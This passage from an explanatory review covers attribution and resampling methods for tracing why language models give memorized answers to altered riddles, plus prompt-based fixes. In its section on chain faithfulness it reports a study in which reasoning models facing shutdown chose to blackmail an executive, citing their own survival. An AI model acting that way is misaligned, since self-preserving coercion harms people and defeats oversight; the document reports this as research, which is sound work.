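If "my son" contributes 0.05 directly to the answer and 0.6 to the word "mother" in the chain, and "mother" contributes 0.9 to the answer, the total for "my son" is 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.59. This calculation assumes that influence multiplies along a route, and any errors in the direct scores carry over into the total.

### Resampling one sentence at a time

The sentence in which the memorized answer first appears may not be the one that settled the matter, since a model can mention an answer, reject it and come back to it later. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure the effect of each sentence by having the model rewrite the rest of the chain:

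1. They keep everything before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times. Each continuation starts with a new sentence and ends with an answer.
2. They let the model continue another 100 times with the original sentence in place.
3. They discard continuations from the first set if the new sentence means much the same as the original.
4. They compare the answers in the two sets.

If $S$ is the original sentence, $T$ the new one, and $A$ and $A'$ the answers with and without $S$, the importance of the sentence is

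$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\,\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions of answers are the same and grows as they move apart. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a sentence makes the memorized answer more or less common. For altered puzzles, the difference in how often that answer appears would be more useful. If 90% of continuations give the memorized answer, "7", after "This is the classic river-crossing puzzle", and 40% do after a different sentence, the first sentence raises the rate by 50 percentage points.

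Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 reasoning chains from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on ten difficult mathematics problems. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt generally had more effect on the answer than sentences that did calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, gives the opposite impression.

In one problem, as in an altered puzzle, a familiar rule gives the wrong answer. The task is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero, so the answer is 19. The model's reasoning was leading to 20 until the thirteenth sentence, which introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal. Resampling shows a large rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forcing an immediate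 answer does not reveal this rise, because the calculation that leads to 19 comes later.

Gradient scores can't replace resampling, because they estimate how strongly each token in a fixed chain affects one chosen word. But they need only one backward pass, while resampling an average chain of 144 sentences, with 100 continuations per sentence, takes about 14,400 continuations. Resampling doesn't require access to the model's internals, but the model has to accept a partial chain and continue it. Bogdan and colleagues did not test gradients, but they did compare resampling with an internal method that blocks attention to a sentence, and found an average rank correlation of only 0.20. Among earlier work, they list a 2023 study by Skyler Wu and colleagues, *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, but it predates models trained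 to reason at length and is now mainly of historical interest.

For altered puzzles, resampling can find the sentence in the model's reasoning that determined the answer, and occlusion or gradients can then trace that sentence back to parts of the prompt.

If a researcher removes a sentence such as "This is the classic river-crossing puzzle" from a model's reasoning, the model may write something similar a few sentences later and give the same answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample until the content does not reappear. They call the number of attempts this takes the sentence's *resilience*, and they measure the sentence's effect only on chains that no longer contain its content in any form.

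They also found that inserting sentences written by hand, or taken from other reasoning chains, usually had little effect. Sentences with a similar meaning had a much larger effect when the model itself generated them at that point. So if a researcher inserts "But the surgeon is the boy's father" and the answer doesn't change, the reason may simply be that the sentence was out of place.

### What models write about altered puzzles

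Mukhopadhyay and colleagues examined 50 solutions to altered puzzles, ten from each of five open models. They split each solution into steps and checked the premise and conclusion of every step. The ranges in the table cover the five models.

| Type of step | Premise | Conclusion | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logically sound | Right | Right | 46–51% |
| Deductive or compounded failure | Right (deductive) or wrong (compounded) | Wrong | 25–35% |
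| Fortuitous correctness | Wrong | Right | Under 6% |
| Declarative statement | Repeats a clue or an earlier result | None | 17–19% |

Premises that misstate a clue, such as "each ant picks a direction at random", are the errors most relevant to an altered detail. These made up 18–22% of the premise errors. Insufficient evidence (24–27%) and unsupported assumptions (21–23%) were more common, and mistakes carried over from earlier steps made up another 17–20%.

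These categories describe what is wrong with a step, not where the error came from. An assumption that the model recalled from the original puzzle gets the same label as one it made up, so the shares don't measure memorization. Malek and colleagues' counts of context corruption are more useful for that. Another weakness is that the automated grader is instructed to judge each conclusion as if the premise were true. If a model wrongly assumes that the ants choose at random and correctly deduces eight possible patterns, the grader should label the step "fortuitous correctness", although the definitions for human annotators make it a compounded failure.

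When Qwen gave a wrong answer, it took 51.1 steps on average and as many as 179. The averages for the other four models ranged from 5.0 (Llama) to 8.8 (Phi). Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest that long reasoning in wrong answers often reflects digression rather than recovery. But they give no step counts for correct answers, and Qwen was the most accurate of the five models, so these figures don't show that longer reasoning reduced accuracy.

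*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* contains a more direct measure of recall, the *contamination ratio*. The researchers convert each paragraph $r^i$ of a chain into an embedding and compare it with the solution to the original problem and the solution to the altered one. The ratio is the share of the $p$ paragraphs that are more similar to the original solution:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{sim}(r^i, \text{original}) > \text{sim}(r^i, \text{altered})\big]$$

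Accuracy hardly changed until the contamination ratio reached about 40%, then fell sharply. A paragraph can count as contaminated even if it mentions the original solution only to reject it, which may be why moderate ratios had little effect. In reasoning models, contamination tended to get worse as the reasoning went on.

The researchers also describe how models override the conditions. Models that overcomplicated a clear question sometimes switched between readings partway through, while those that followed only some of the conditions typically kept to the later or more noticeable ones. One altered problem states that $z$ is a positive real number, but models treated it as a complex number of modulus 4, presumably because the original problem does. The sentence in the reasoning where a model makes such a change would be a natural target for attribution.

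### Does reasoning reduce the failure?

The cleanest comparison uses the same model with its reasoning mode on and off. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* makes this comparison for four models on 80 trivial versions of ten kinds of well-known puzzle, with 16 replies to each. The last two columns give the share of replies that a grading model judged to have taken the altered condition into account.

| Model | % correct, reasoning off | % correct, reasoning on | % recognized condition, off | % recognized condition, on |
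|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 | 84.2 | 96.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 | 86.2 | 97.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 | 89.3 | 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |

Reasoning made no difference to Gemini's accuracy and lowered that of the other three models by 20 to 30 points. With reasoning on, both Qwen models recognized the altered condition more often but used it correctly less often, which looks more like rejecting a detail they had noticed than overlooking it. However, the grading model counted the condition as recognized if any part of the first 15 paragraphs resembled the correct solution, and a long reasoning chain has more chances to match.

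Stopping Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens raised its score on one set of altered competition problems from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered its score on the original problems from 72.8% to 28.7%. Longer reasoning can also help. On another set of altered problems, OpenAI's o4-mini improved from 26.5% to 38.5% when its reasoning effort went from low to high.

Comparisons between different models are less informative. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues present o3 as the "thinking" counterpart of GPT-4o. It solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o missed, and missed only three that GPT-4o solved. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed, but missed 25 that the older model solved. Training differences other than reasoning could explain either result. In Malek and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did worse on the trivial puzzles than ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash.

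These results are too mixed to show that reasoning generally reduces the failure, and they all come from models released by mid-2025. The 2026 studies of altered puzzles don't settle the question for newer models, because Fascendini and colleagues left thinking modes off and Avena and colleagues don't report how many answers were wrong.

### Can a chain be taken at its word?

A reason that a model writes down may have little effect on its answer. Macar and colleagues had four reasoning models play an office assistant that is about to be shut down and could blackmail the executive responsible. Some reasoning chains that led to blackmail included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like a motive. But such statements disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, and their absence had almost no effect on the decision. Macar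 and colleagues don't claim that this rules out a motive inside the model.

Likewise, a model that writes "this must be a typo" and then recites the famous answer might have given that answer anyway. Resampling until the chain no longer mentions a typo would test this.

A chain can also leave out something that affected the answer. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues added hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" to multiple-choice questions for the same small version of DeepSeek-R1. They chose 40 questions on which a wrong hint made the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked a chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of the chain into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on. At each point, they sampled 100 answers.

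The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, and no single sentence caused the rise. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. Macar and colleagues call such chains "nudged reasoning", meaning that the reasoning leads to the answer but the hint biases many small choices along the way. Because they selected chains that did not mention the hint, the experiment does not show how common such omissions are.

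Familiar wording might work like one of these hints. A chain about the altered river crossing might never mention the famous puzzle but still be biased towards seven crossings at every step. The two-step method would then have no single sentence to attribute. A researcher could instead copy the chain, one sentence at a time, into the unfamiliar version about the technician's lift, changing the nouns to match. After each addition, they would record the share of "7" answers. A steady increase would suggest that the bias is spread through the reasoning. No change would be harder to interpret, because the edited sentences may no longer resemble anything the model would write.

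## Can the wrong answer be traced to training text?

Occlusion, resampling and attribution graphs examine a model after training. They can show that "I can't operate" makes the answer "mother" more likely, but not why the model learned to connect the two. The training text may have contained the surgeon riddle thousands of times. Or the model may have learned from articles about gender stereotypes that a surgeon whose identity is unexplained in a story usually turns out to be a woman, which wouldn't require a copy of the riddle. Each phrase in the prompt could get the same score in either case.

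A claim that a model memorized the answer needs evidence about the model's training text. Developers of most commercial models keep this text secret, but anyone can test what a model can recite.

### Finishing a riddle from its opening words

Fascendini and colleagues gave nine models the first 40% of the words of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. They chose 40% after a pilot because the first 20% was often too short to identify the riddle, while the first 60% left little to complete except a stock question such as "How is that possible?", which a model could guess. They compared each continuation with the real text using ROUGE-L, which scores similarity from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. They counted a score of at least 0.8 as nearly verbatim.

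| Model | Mean similarity | Nearly verbatim, % of 30 riddles | Exact match, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 43 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 43 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.62 | 27 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.57 | 30 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.54 | 30 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.48 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.44 | 30 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.41 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.35 | 10 | 0 |

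All nine models completed the echo riddle nearly verbatim, and six did the same for a map riddle. There were also riddles that no model could complete this way. The models that recited more riddles also solved more of the originals (rank correlation 0.88).

One analysis relates how well each model recalled a riddle to its accuracy on the original and altered versions. It uses odds, which are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. When recall was one standard deviation higher, the odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.84), and the odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high (0.64 to 0.90). For example, a model with an 80% chance of solving an original has odds of 4. Multiplying those odds by 1.43 gives 5.72, or a chance of about 85%. The same calculation with 0.76 turns a 50% chance on an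 altered riddle into about 43%.

This result is useful because better recall goes with higher accuracy on the original riddles but lower accuracy on the altered ones. If the riddles that models recite well were just easier, or the models that recite well were just more capable, better recall should go with higher accuracy on both versions. A memorized answer should help on the original and hurt on the altered version, which matches the data. This is still only a correlation, and the effect on the altered versions is fairly small.

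Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recited 13 of the 30 riddles, but Gemini solved far more of the altered ones. The rank correlation between mean similarity and accuracy on the altered riddles, calculated from the published figures, is only about −0.33 across all nine models, but about −0.71 without Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The recitation test has weaknesses too. Someone who had never seen the riddle "Has keys but can't open locks. What am I?" might well complete it from the first four words, although Fascendini and colleagues, who include it in their set, write that a model can produce such text only by retrieving it. Running the test on newly written riddles would show how much a model can guess. The test can also miss memorization, since Qwen3.5 closely paraphrased many riddles but recited only one. The surgeon riddle isn't in the set, so the study has no recall figure for it.

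### Texts that influenced the answer and texts that resemble it

Even if a model recited a riddle perfectly, that would show only that the riddle was in its training data. A particular text *influenced* the answer only if the model would have answered differently, or with a different probability, without having seen it. A text can resemble the answer without making it more likely. A web page that prints the surgeon riddle and argues that the boy has two fathers closely resembles the model's prompt and reply, but it probably made "mother" slightly less likely. An essay on hidden bias may have made that answer more likely even if it never mentions a crash or a riddle.

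The direct test is to remove a text, train the model again and compare the answers. Nobody can afford to do this for every text, so *influence functions* estimate the result from gradients. For the contrastive score $C$ and a training text $z$, the influence is

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta C^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. $L(z)$ is the loss on the training text $z$, which is high when the model gives the text a low probability. Its gradient shows how training on $z$ changes the parameters, and the gradient of $C$ shows which parameter changes favour "mother" over "father". The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss and accounts for how sharply each change would raise the loss on the other training texts. A positive result means that $z$ pushed the model towards "mother".

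For a model with 8 billion parameters, $H$ would have about 64 quintillion entries, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC. Rosser and Lee report in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that EK-FAC took about two hours on eight high-end graphics processors to score only 25,000 training examples.

For the surgeon riddle, an influence function could find texts that affect the answer without resembling the riddle, and it could give the page about two fathers a negative score. But if the training data contains several thousand copies of the riddle, each might have only a tiny influence, since removing one leaves all the others. Redundant trigger phrases cause the same problem. A researcher would have to group the copies and add up their scores, because a ranking of individual texts could place every copy below one unusual document.

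*Gradient tracing in representation space* is a newer approach that avoids parameter gradients, which are noisy and take a lot of computation. It links an output to training texts through the model's internal activations and their gradients. Its developers have tested it on harmful content, backdoors (hidden triggers planted in the training data) and contaminated knowledge. They report that it can identify individual phrases as well as whole texts, so it might pick out the one sentence that gives the riddle's answer on a long web page about unconscious bias. Its scores are also estimates, and only retraining could confirm them.

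Exact-match search is much simpler. OLMoTrace, a tool for the open OLMo models, looks for long passages of a model's output that also occur word for word in the training data. It could show that "the surgeon is the boy's mother" appears in that data. It could also show that the altered version does not appear there in the same words, whereas most research on altered puzzles has to assume the altered version is absent. But a match doesn't show that the model used the text, a paraphrase produces no match, and the one-word reply "mother" would match millions of unrelated documents. The search also requires access to the training data, which rules out most of the models in the altered-riddle studies.

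### Removing the suspected texts

Rosser and Lee checked several attribution methods by removing the texts each method identified and training again. Their first experiment mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, so they knew which texts the methods should identify. Training on the mixture made a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, a side effect called emergent misalignment. Each method then chose 6,000 texts to remove.

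| How the texts were chosen | Share of the bad texts removed, % | Harmful answers after retraining, % |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.72 |
| At random | 50.3 | 13.94 |
| EK-FAC | 70.8 | 12.15 |
| Similar changes in activations | 67.6 | 6.14 |
| Probe | 76.4 | 2.65 |
| Language model that reads each text | 97.3 | 0.00 |

The influence method removed more of the bad texts than the activation method, but it was barely better than chance at reducing harmful answers. Having another language model read all the texts worked best, which makes sense because bad financial advice is easy to recognize. The surgeon riddle would also be easy to recognize, but the essay on hidden bias would not.

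Their main experiment used a low-compute version of the fine-tuning stage of OLMo 3 7B, in which a model learns to behave like an assistant. They looked at seven habits that appeared after this stage, including using bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that a method ranked as most responsible. This was mostly no better than removing examples at random, with refusing harmful requests the only clear exception. About 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", but removing the top 10% did not make the model say such phrases less often.

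Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned many of these habits in earlier training and that fine-tuning only brought them out. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a more successful case, in which OLMo 2 7B had begun to comply with some harmful requests during a late stage of training. The company reports that removing the examples its probes flagged and then retraining significantly reduced the behaviour.

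A memorized answer is narrower than a habit such as bold formatting, so it may be easier to trace. But it probably comes from the huge amount of web text used in the first stage of training, which neither experiment covered. In that case, removing every copy of the surgeon riddle from the fine-tuning data would not correct the wrong answer.

Researchers could get around this by inventing a riddle, adding 0, 10 or 1,000 copies of it to the training data of otherwise identical small models, and then giving each model an altered version. If models trained on more copies gave the planted answer more often, that would establish memorization as the cause. Researchers could also use these models to test whether an attribution method can find the planted copies. The evidence would be experimental rather than correlational, though it would not prove that the surgeon error in a commercial model has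 the same origin.

### Steerling-8B, a model built for attribution

Guide Labs, a start-up, designed its own model around attribution instead of adding attribution to a finished model. In the release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company claims that this is the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts people can understand and to its training data. Guide Labs argues that attribution methods are unreliable on ordinary models. In one example it gives, fifteen attribution methods produced plausible-looking explanations for an image classifier even though its last layer had random values.

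Steerling-8B is a *diffusion* language model. During training, a mask token replaces some of the words, and the model learns to restore them. When generating text, it works in blocks, filling in several positions together. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical paper, explains how it computes each attribution.

For the prompt, the paper uses integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline, which appears in training. But the paper overstates this when it describes the whole path from the mask to the real word as states the model was trained on, because the points in between are blends of the two, which training never uses.

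Using a mask the model knows from training doesn't stop it from filling gaps in a famous puzzle from memory. It may even make this more likely, because the model was trained entirely to predict masked text.

For concepts, the company first had language models annotate the training text, which produced a library of about 33,000 labels. These cover topics, such as "Investing and Capital Markets", as well as tone. During training, the model learned a vector for each label and found about 100,000 further concepts without labels. Just before the output layer, a module splits the model's internal vector into a known part $\hat k$, a discovered part $\hat u$ and a remainder $\varepsilon$. The logit of a token $y$ is then an exact sum:

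$$z_y = \hat k \cdot W_y + \hat u \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

$W_y$ is the output layer's vector for the token. If concept $i$ has activation $k_i$ and vector $K_i$, its contribution is $k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y)$. The contrastive score would use the difference between the vectors for "mother" and "father" in place of $W_y$.

Guide Labs reports that over 84% of the contribution to tokens in a held-out set of text comes from the concept module. That figure includes discovered concepts, which have no human label, so the share from human-labeled concepts must be smaller. The sum also covers only the late part of the computation. It shows how much an active concept added to the logit, but not why the concept was active, because the layers that activate it are an ordinary transformer.

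To search the training data, the software splits the output into chunks and averages the model's internal vectors over each one. A small network converts each average into the format of a different model, which had already computed vectors for about 11 billion chunks of training text. The software then returns the training chunks with the most similar vectors. When tested on chunks taken from those 11 billion, the search returned the identical chunk among its top ten results 96.8% of the time, so it is good at finding similar text.

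The paper states that this is similarity, not influence, and calls it a "scalable proxy" for influence. The company is less careful in its announcements. In February it referred to the training data that "drove the output", and in a later post, Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), to documents that "shaped" it. One example in that post pairs the sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th US president" with a page about Abraham Lincoln. The page is similar to the sentence, but the model can hardly have learned Obama's number from it.

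For the altered surgeon riddle, the search would probably return copies of the original riddle. It might return the same copies if the model correctly answered "father", since the two versions share most of the story. Treating those copies as the source of the mistake would require evidence that they come up more often for wrong answers than for right ones.

### The request for a bad output

In a public discussion of the February release, a commenter pointed out that all the examples showed good outputs. The commenter wrote that attribution would be most useful when a model gets something wrong, and listed over-eager matching to similar, well-known questions among the possible errors. That is a fair description of the altered-puzzle failure. A developer of the model agreed and promised to show over the following weeks how to debug all of these cases.

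The March 2026 post does contain bad outputs. The model gives instructions for smoke bombs and lists household materials for an explosive device, and the company presents similar texts from the training data. The company then changed the explosive-device answer to a refusal by copying the concept activations of the sentence "I cannot help with that" over those of the prompt. This doesn't test the diagnosis, because overwriting the activations could produce a refusal even if nobody had identified the concepts responsible for the original answer.

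*Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026), a June post presenting the company's chat platform, comes closer. Plant and Guo asked the model to describe a computer scientist, and it described a man. When they suppressed a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", the description became gender-neutral. This is a single demonstration, and they did not repeat the sampling or suppress another concept for comparison. The platform did not yet offer input attribution, which they list as a coming feature.

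Neither post shows the model confusing a question with a better-known one, which is the case that matters most for altered puzzles. The technical paper doesn't show this either. Its worked example of all three attributions is a sensible answer to someone who asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. So the company has partly kept its promise, with examples of harmful and biased outputs.

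An outsider could try it, since Guide Labs published the base model's weights. They would first need to check that Steerling-8B answers the original riddle correctly and the altered one incorrectly. If so, subtracting each concept's contribution to "father" from its contribution to "mother" would show which concepts favoured the wrong answer. Setting those concepts to zero would test whether they affected the answer.

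### Are the labelled concepts the real causes?

A LessWrong post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises a more basic objection. Guide Labs trained the model to make its internal activations match the concept labels. The post compares this to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the same signals that people use to inspect it. The model could learn to produce activations that look right to an observer while computing its output in some other way. The labelled concepts might then have no causal effect on the output.

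In the public discussion, the developers replied that the concepts cannot be just for display, because the output layer receives its input through them. Anyone can calculate a concept's effect on any token's logit. The developers also contrast their method with sparse autoencoders, which extract concepts from a finished model and can find different ones each time they are trained. Steerling-8B learned its concepts during its own training.

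This answers the objection as the post states it. A concept vector with a large contribution does change the logit, as a matter of arithmetic, but its label may not describe everything the vector encodes. The technical paper calls this problem *concept leakage* and gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes information about gender. The calculated contribution would be correct, but a person reading "sports" would misunderstand it. Similarly, a concept labelled "family" could encode a trace of the surgeon riddle and its usual answer, and the list of concepts would show only "family".

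To limit leakage, Guide Labs sometimes replaced the model's own concept activations with the correct labels during training, so that the model could not rely on extra information carried in those activations. The training also penalized overlap between the labelled and the discovered concepts, but only linear overlap. The company reports that removing the remainder $\varepsilon$ had little effect on several benchmarks, which suggests that the model does not rely mainly on the remainder. However, the memorized answer to one riddle could be stored in the remainder, or in a discovered concept without a label, and hardly affect a benchmark score.

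## Does an attribution help to fix the failure?

Knowing that "I can't operate" pushes a model towards "mother" doesn't correct the model's answer to the altered surgeon riddle. The attribution is useful to a developer if it leads to a change that corrects the answer and also works on prompts that weren't used to find it. A single corrected reply may be luck, or almost any edit might have changed the answer. The developer should therefore also compare the change with one that doesn't require attribution scores, such as telling the model to think first.

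### From a heatmap to an edit

An early example comes from Rumbelow (2024), in *PIZZA*, the post that introduced the attribution tool of that name. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date, had failed a question about a false belief. Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", John enters the room, and the model has to say in one word what he thinks is in the box. The expected answer is "pencils", because John has seen only the label. PIZZA changed parts of the prompt and measured the effect on the output:

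| Part of the prompt | Score of each token |
|---|---|
| "Mary puts an apple" | 0.32, 0.25, 0.15, 0.36 |
| "pencils" (three tokens) | 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 |
| "What does he think is" | 0.03 each |
| "Answer in 1 word" | 0.14, 0.26, 0.27, 0.31 |

Rumbelow noticed the high scores for "Answer in 1 word", changed that instruction and got a better answer. The instruction scored well above the label, but "apple" had the highest score of all, so the scores alone were not enough to identify the instruction as the part to change.

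The scores are also not contrastive, and a request for one word makes every one-word answer more likely, including "pencils". The edit may have worked because it let the model write reasoning before its answer, which was already standard advice in 2024. PIZZA also had to divide the text with GPT-2's tokenizer because OpenAI's newer one was not available to it, so the pieces it changed may not match the tokens GPT-3.5 received. This mismatch probably matters less than the lack of repeated trials. One corrected reply can show that a heatmap may suggest a useful edit, but not that the edit works reliably on this question or any other.

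*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool for the same kind of work, which uses gradient scores. In the paper's illustration, a developer is building a restaurant guide on Gemma, and the model recommends quiche to a user who can't eat eggs. The heatmap highlights a line in the second of the prompt's three worked examples, which notes that onion soup contains onions, which the diner in that example dislikes. The next line recommends the soup anyway, which is a copying mistake. The scores led the developer to the right part of a long prompt, though careful proofreading would also have found the mistake.

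In another of their cases, the model set up a school mathematics problem with the right numbers but miscalculated the result. When the developer removed some calculation notes from the prompt, the heatmap became more focused on the relevant numbers, but the answer was still wrong. Anyone who judged the edit by the heatmap alone would have wrongly concluded that it had worked.

With an altered puzzle, the developer also can't delete the trigger phrases, because they are part of the user's question. Li and colleagues found that replacing the short distance in the car wash question moved every model towards "drive". But a model needs to know the distance to give good advice about whether to walk or drive to get coffee. Tan and colleagues instead substitute a token in the reply, but choosing that token requires knowing what a correct reply looks like. In practice, a developer can change the instructions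 around the question or train the model differently.

### Making the model state the task first

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) looked for instructions that would correct the car wash answer. Jo had noticed that InterviewMate, a system that coaches people during job interviews, answered "drive" when ordinary chatbots answered "walk". InterviewMate's instructions had several parts, so Jo tested them separately and together on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 replies for each combination.

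One part was STAR, a format from interview training that makes the model write down the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. Another was a user profile, which stated that the car was parked in the driveway.

| Instructions given before the question | Correct replies out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| Role and profile | 6 |
| Role and STAR | 17 |
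| Role, STAR and profile | 19 |
| Role, STAR, profile and retrieved background | 20 |

Supplying the missing fact helped much less than making the model state the task. In the 17 correct replies with role and STAR, the model stated the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it stated the task as getting the person there.

The experiment is a kind of attribution in which the units are whole blocks of instructions. Jo credits STAR with 85 percentage points and the profile with 10, but these figures depend on the order in which the two are added. STAR adds 85 points without the profile and 65 with it, while the profile adds 30 without STAR and 10 with it. Averaging these gives Shapley values of 75 for STAR and 20 for the profile. The values measure how much each block contributed to the correct answer, but they don't identify which words in the question caused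 the wrong one.

These results come from one question and one model, and the scoring was fragile. Jo's first scoring program looked for the words "walk" and "drive" and classified every reply that discussed both as ambiguous, so every condition scored zero. The second version used 23 text patterns for phrases such as "should drive".

Two weeks later, Jo (2026) reported in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* that the fix had failed in the product itself, InterviewMate, whose instructions had grown to more than 60 lines. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the four STAR steps inside this long prompt produced 0 correct replies out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. In the original ten-line prompt, they produced 20 out of 20, and 100 out of 100 in a repeat. Jo didn't test Sonnet 4.6 on the bare question, so the perfect scores don't show that the model needed STAR.

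Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may make the model answer before it reasons. In a separate manual test, a reply opened with "Walk", went through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. That reply fits the explanation better than the main experiment does. If the model answered too early and then reasoned correctly, its replies should mention that the car has to be there. Jo's patterns found this in none of the 20 replies with the first profile and in 7 of the 20 with the second. The long prompt also asks for most answers in 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps. Jo did not remove either instruction to see which one mattered.

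### Scoring a fix on the originals too

A fix that works on many altered puzzles may do so by making the model treat every puzzle as possibly altered. For example, adding the instruction "Assume nothing that the text does not state" would help with the altered cowboy riddle. But it would work against the right answer to the original, which can be solved only by assuming that Sunday is a horse.

With invented numbers for a set of such riddles, and only two possible answers to each, the result might be:

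| | Memorized answer on originals, % | Memorized answer on altered versions, % | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| With the instruction | 60 | 25 | 35 |

Accuracy on the altered riddles rises from 50% to 75%, which looks like a success. But accuracy on the originals falls from 90% to 60%, and the difference between the columns, which corresponds to Li and colleagues' selectivity, gets slightly smaller. The model gives the memorized answer less often but is no better at recognizing when it applies. If a share $q$ of the riddles people send are altered, the instruction raises overall accuracy only when

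$$25q > 30(1-q)$$

which means that more than about 55% of them would have to be altered.

Cutting Qwen3-32B's reasoning short raised its accuracy on altered competition problems but lowered its accuracy on the originals by about twice as much.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested instructions similar to the invented one. They told five open models not to use external knowledge or make assumptions about missing information. Accuracy on their 149 altered puzzles rose by between 4.7 points (Llama, from 30.9% to 35.6%) and 10.1 points (InternLM, from 26.8% to 36.9%), which is 7 to 15 more puzzles solved per model. The new prompts also required the models to return only a fixed data format, so some of the gain could come from answers that were easier to grade. The reported gains cover only the altered puzzles, so the effect on the originals is unknown. The effect of Wu and colleagues' instructions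 to check feasibility first is likewise unknown for feasible requests, because SaliTrap contains none.

Li and colleagues did test scenarios both with and without a hidden requirement. They put three general instructions in front of the scenarios in CORE-100, their set of matched pairs, and ran them on four models. They registered their twelve comparisons before collecting the data. The table gives the change in selectivity, which can range from −1 to 1.

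| Model | Think step by step | List the necessary conditions | Break the goal into steps or resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |

Six of the twelve changes were negative, and only DeepSeek R1's gain of 0.041 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The instruction that produced this gain resembles Jo's task step, but it made GPT-OSS-120B perform worse.

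GPT-5.4 had a clear error to correct, because it had missed requirements only in scenarios like the car wash, where an object has to be present. Each of the three instructions raised its accuracy on the versions with a requirement by just 0.4 percentage points. The instruction to list the necessary conditions also made it 4.9 points more likely to choose the cautious answer on versions without a requirement, a side effect that a test would not have detected if it had left those versions out.

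A fourth instruction told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. Li and colleagues left it out of the twelve comparisons because it reveals too much about the test. With this instruction, the rate at which DeepSeek R1 gave the cautious answer unnecessarily rose by 31 points, while the model's accuracy hardly changed in cases where the requirement applied.

On their older benchmark, HOB, listing the conditions raised the share of the 500 prompts that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly ten times out of ten from 51.2% to 57.8%. This overall rise hid a fall from 66.9% to 57.0% on prompts where the requirement applied, because the share rose sharply on prompts without a requirement. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of prompt in HOB, so caution can't explain every disagreement between the two benchmarks, which also differ in format and scoring.

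Li and colleagues tested only one wording of each instruction, so a different wording might work better. Their format may also have made the instructions less effective, because models had to put "A" or "B" on the first line of the reply. A model that doesn't reason before it starts its reply would have to choose before it could list any conditions. The replies in Jo's study had no such restriction, which may be one reason the effect there was much larger.

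### Did any of these fixes need an attribution?

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues based their instructions on categories of reasoning error, which they found by reading solutions. Jo started from a product that happened to give the right answer and tested its parts. Li and colleagues used general prompting techniques, which they did not choose based on their occlusion results. Only Rumbelow, and Tenney and colleagues, describe edits based on scores on the prompt, and neither reports whether the edit worked on other prompts. Suppressing a concept in Steerling-8B comes close to a fix found through attribution, but this was demonstrated only once, on a different problem.

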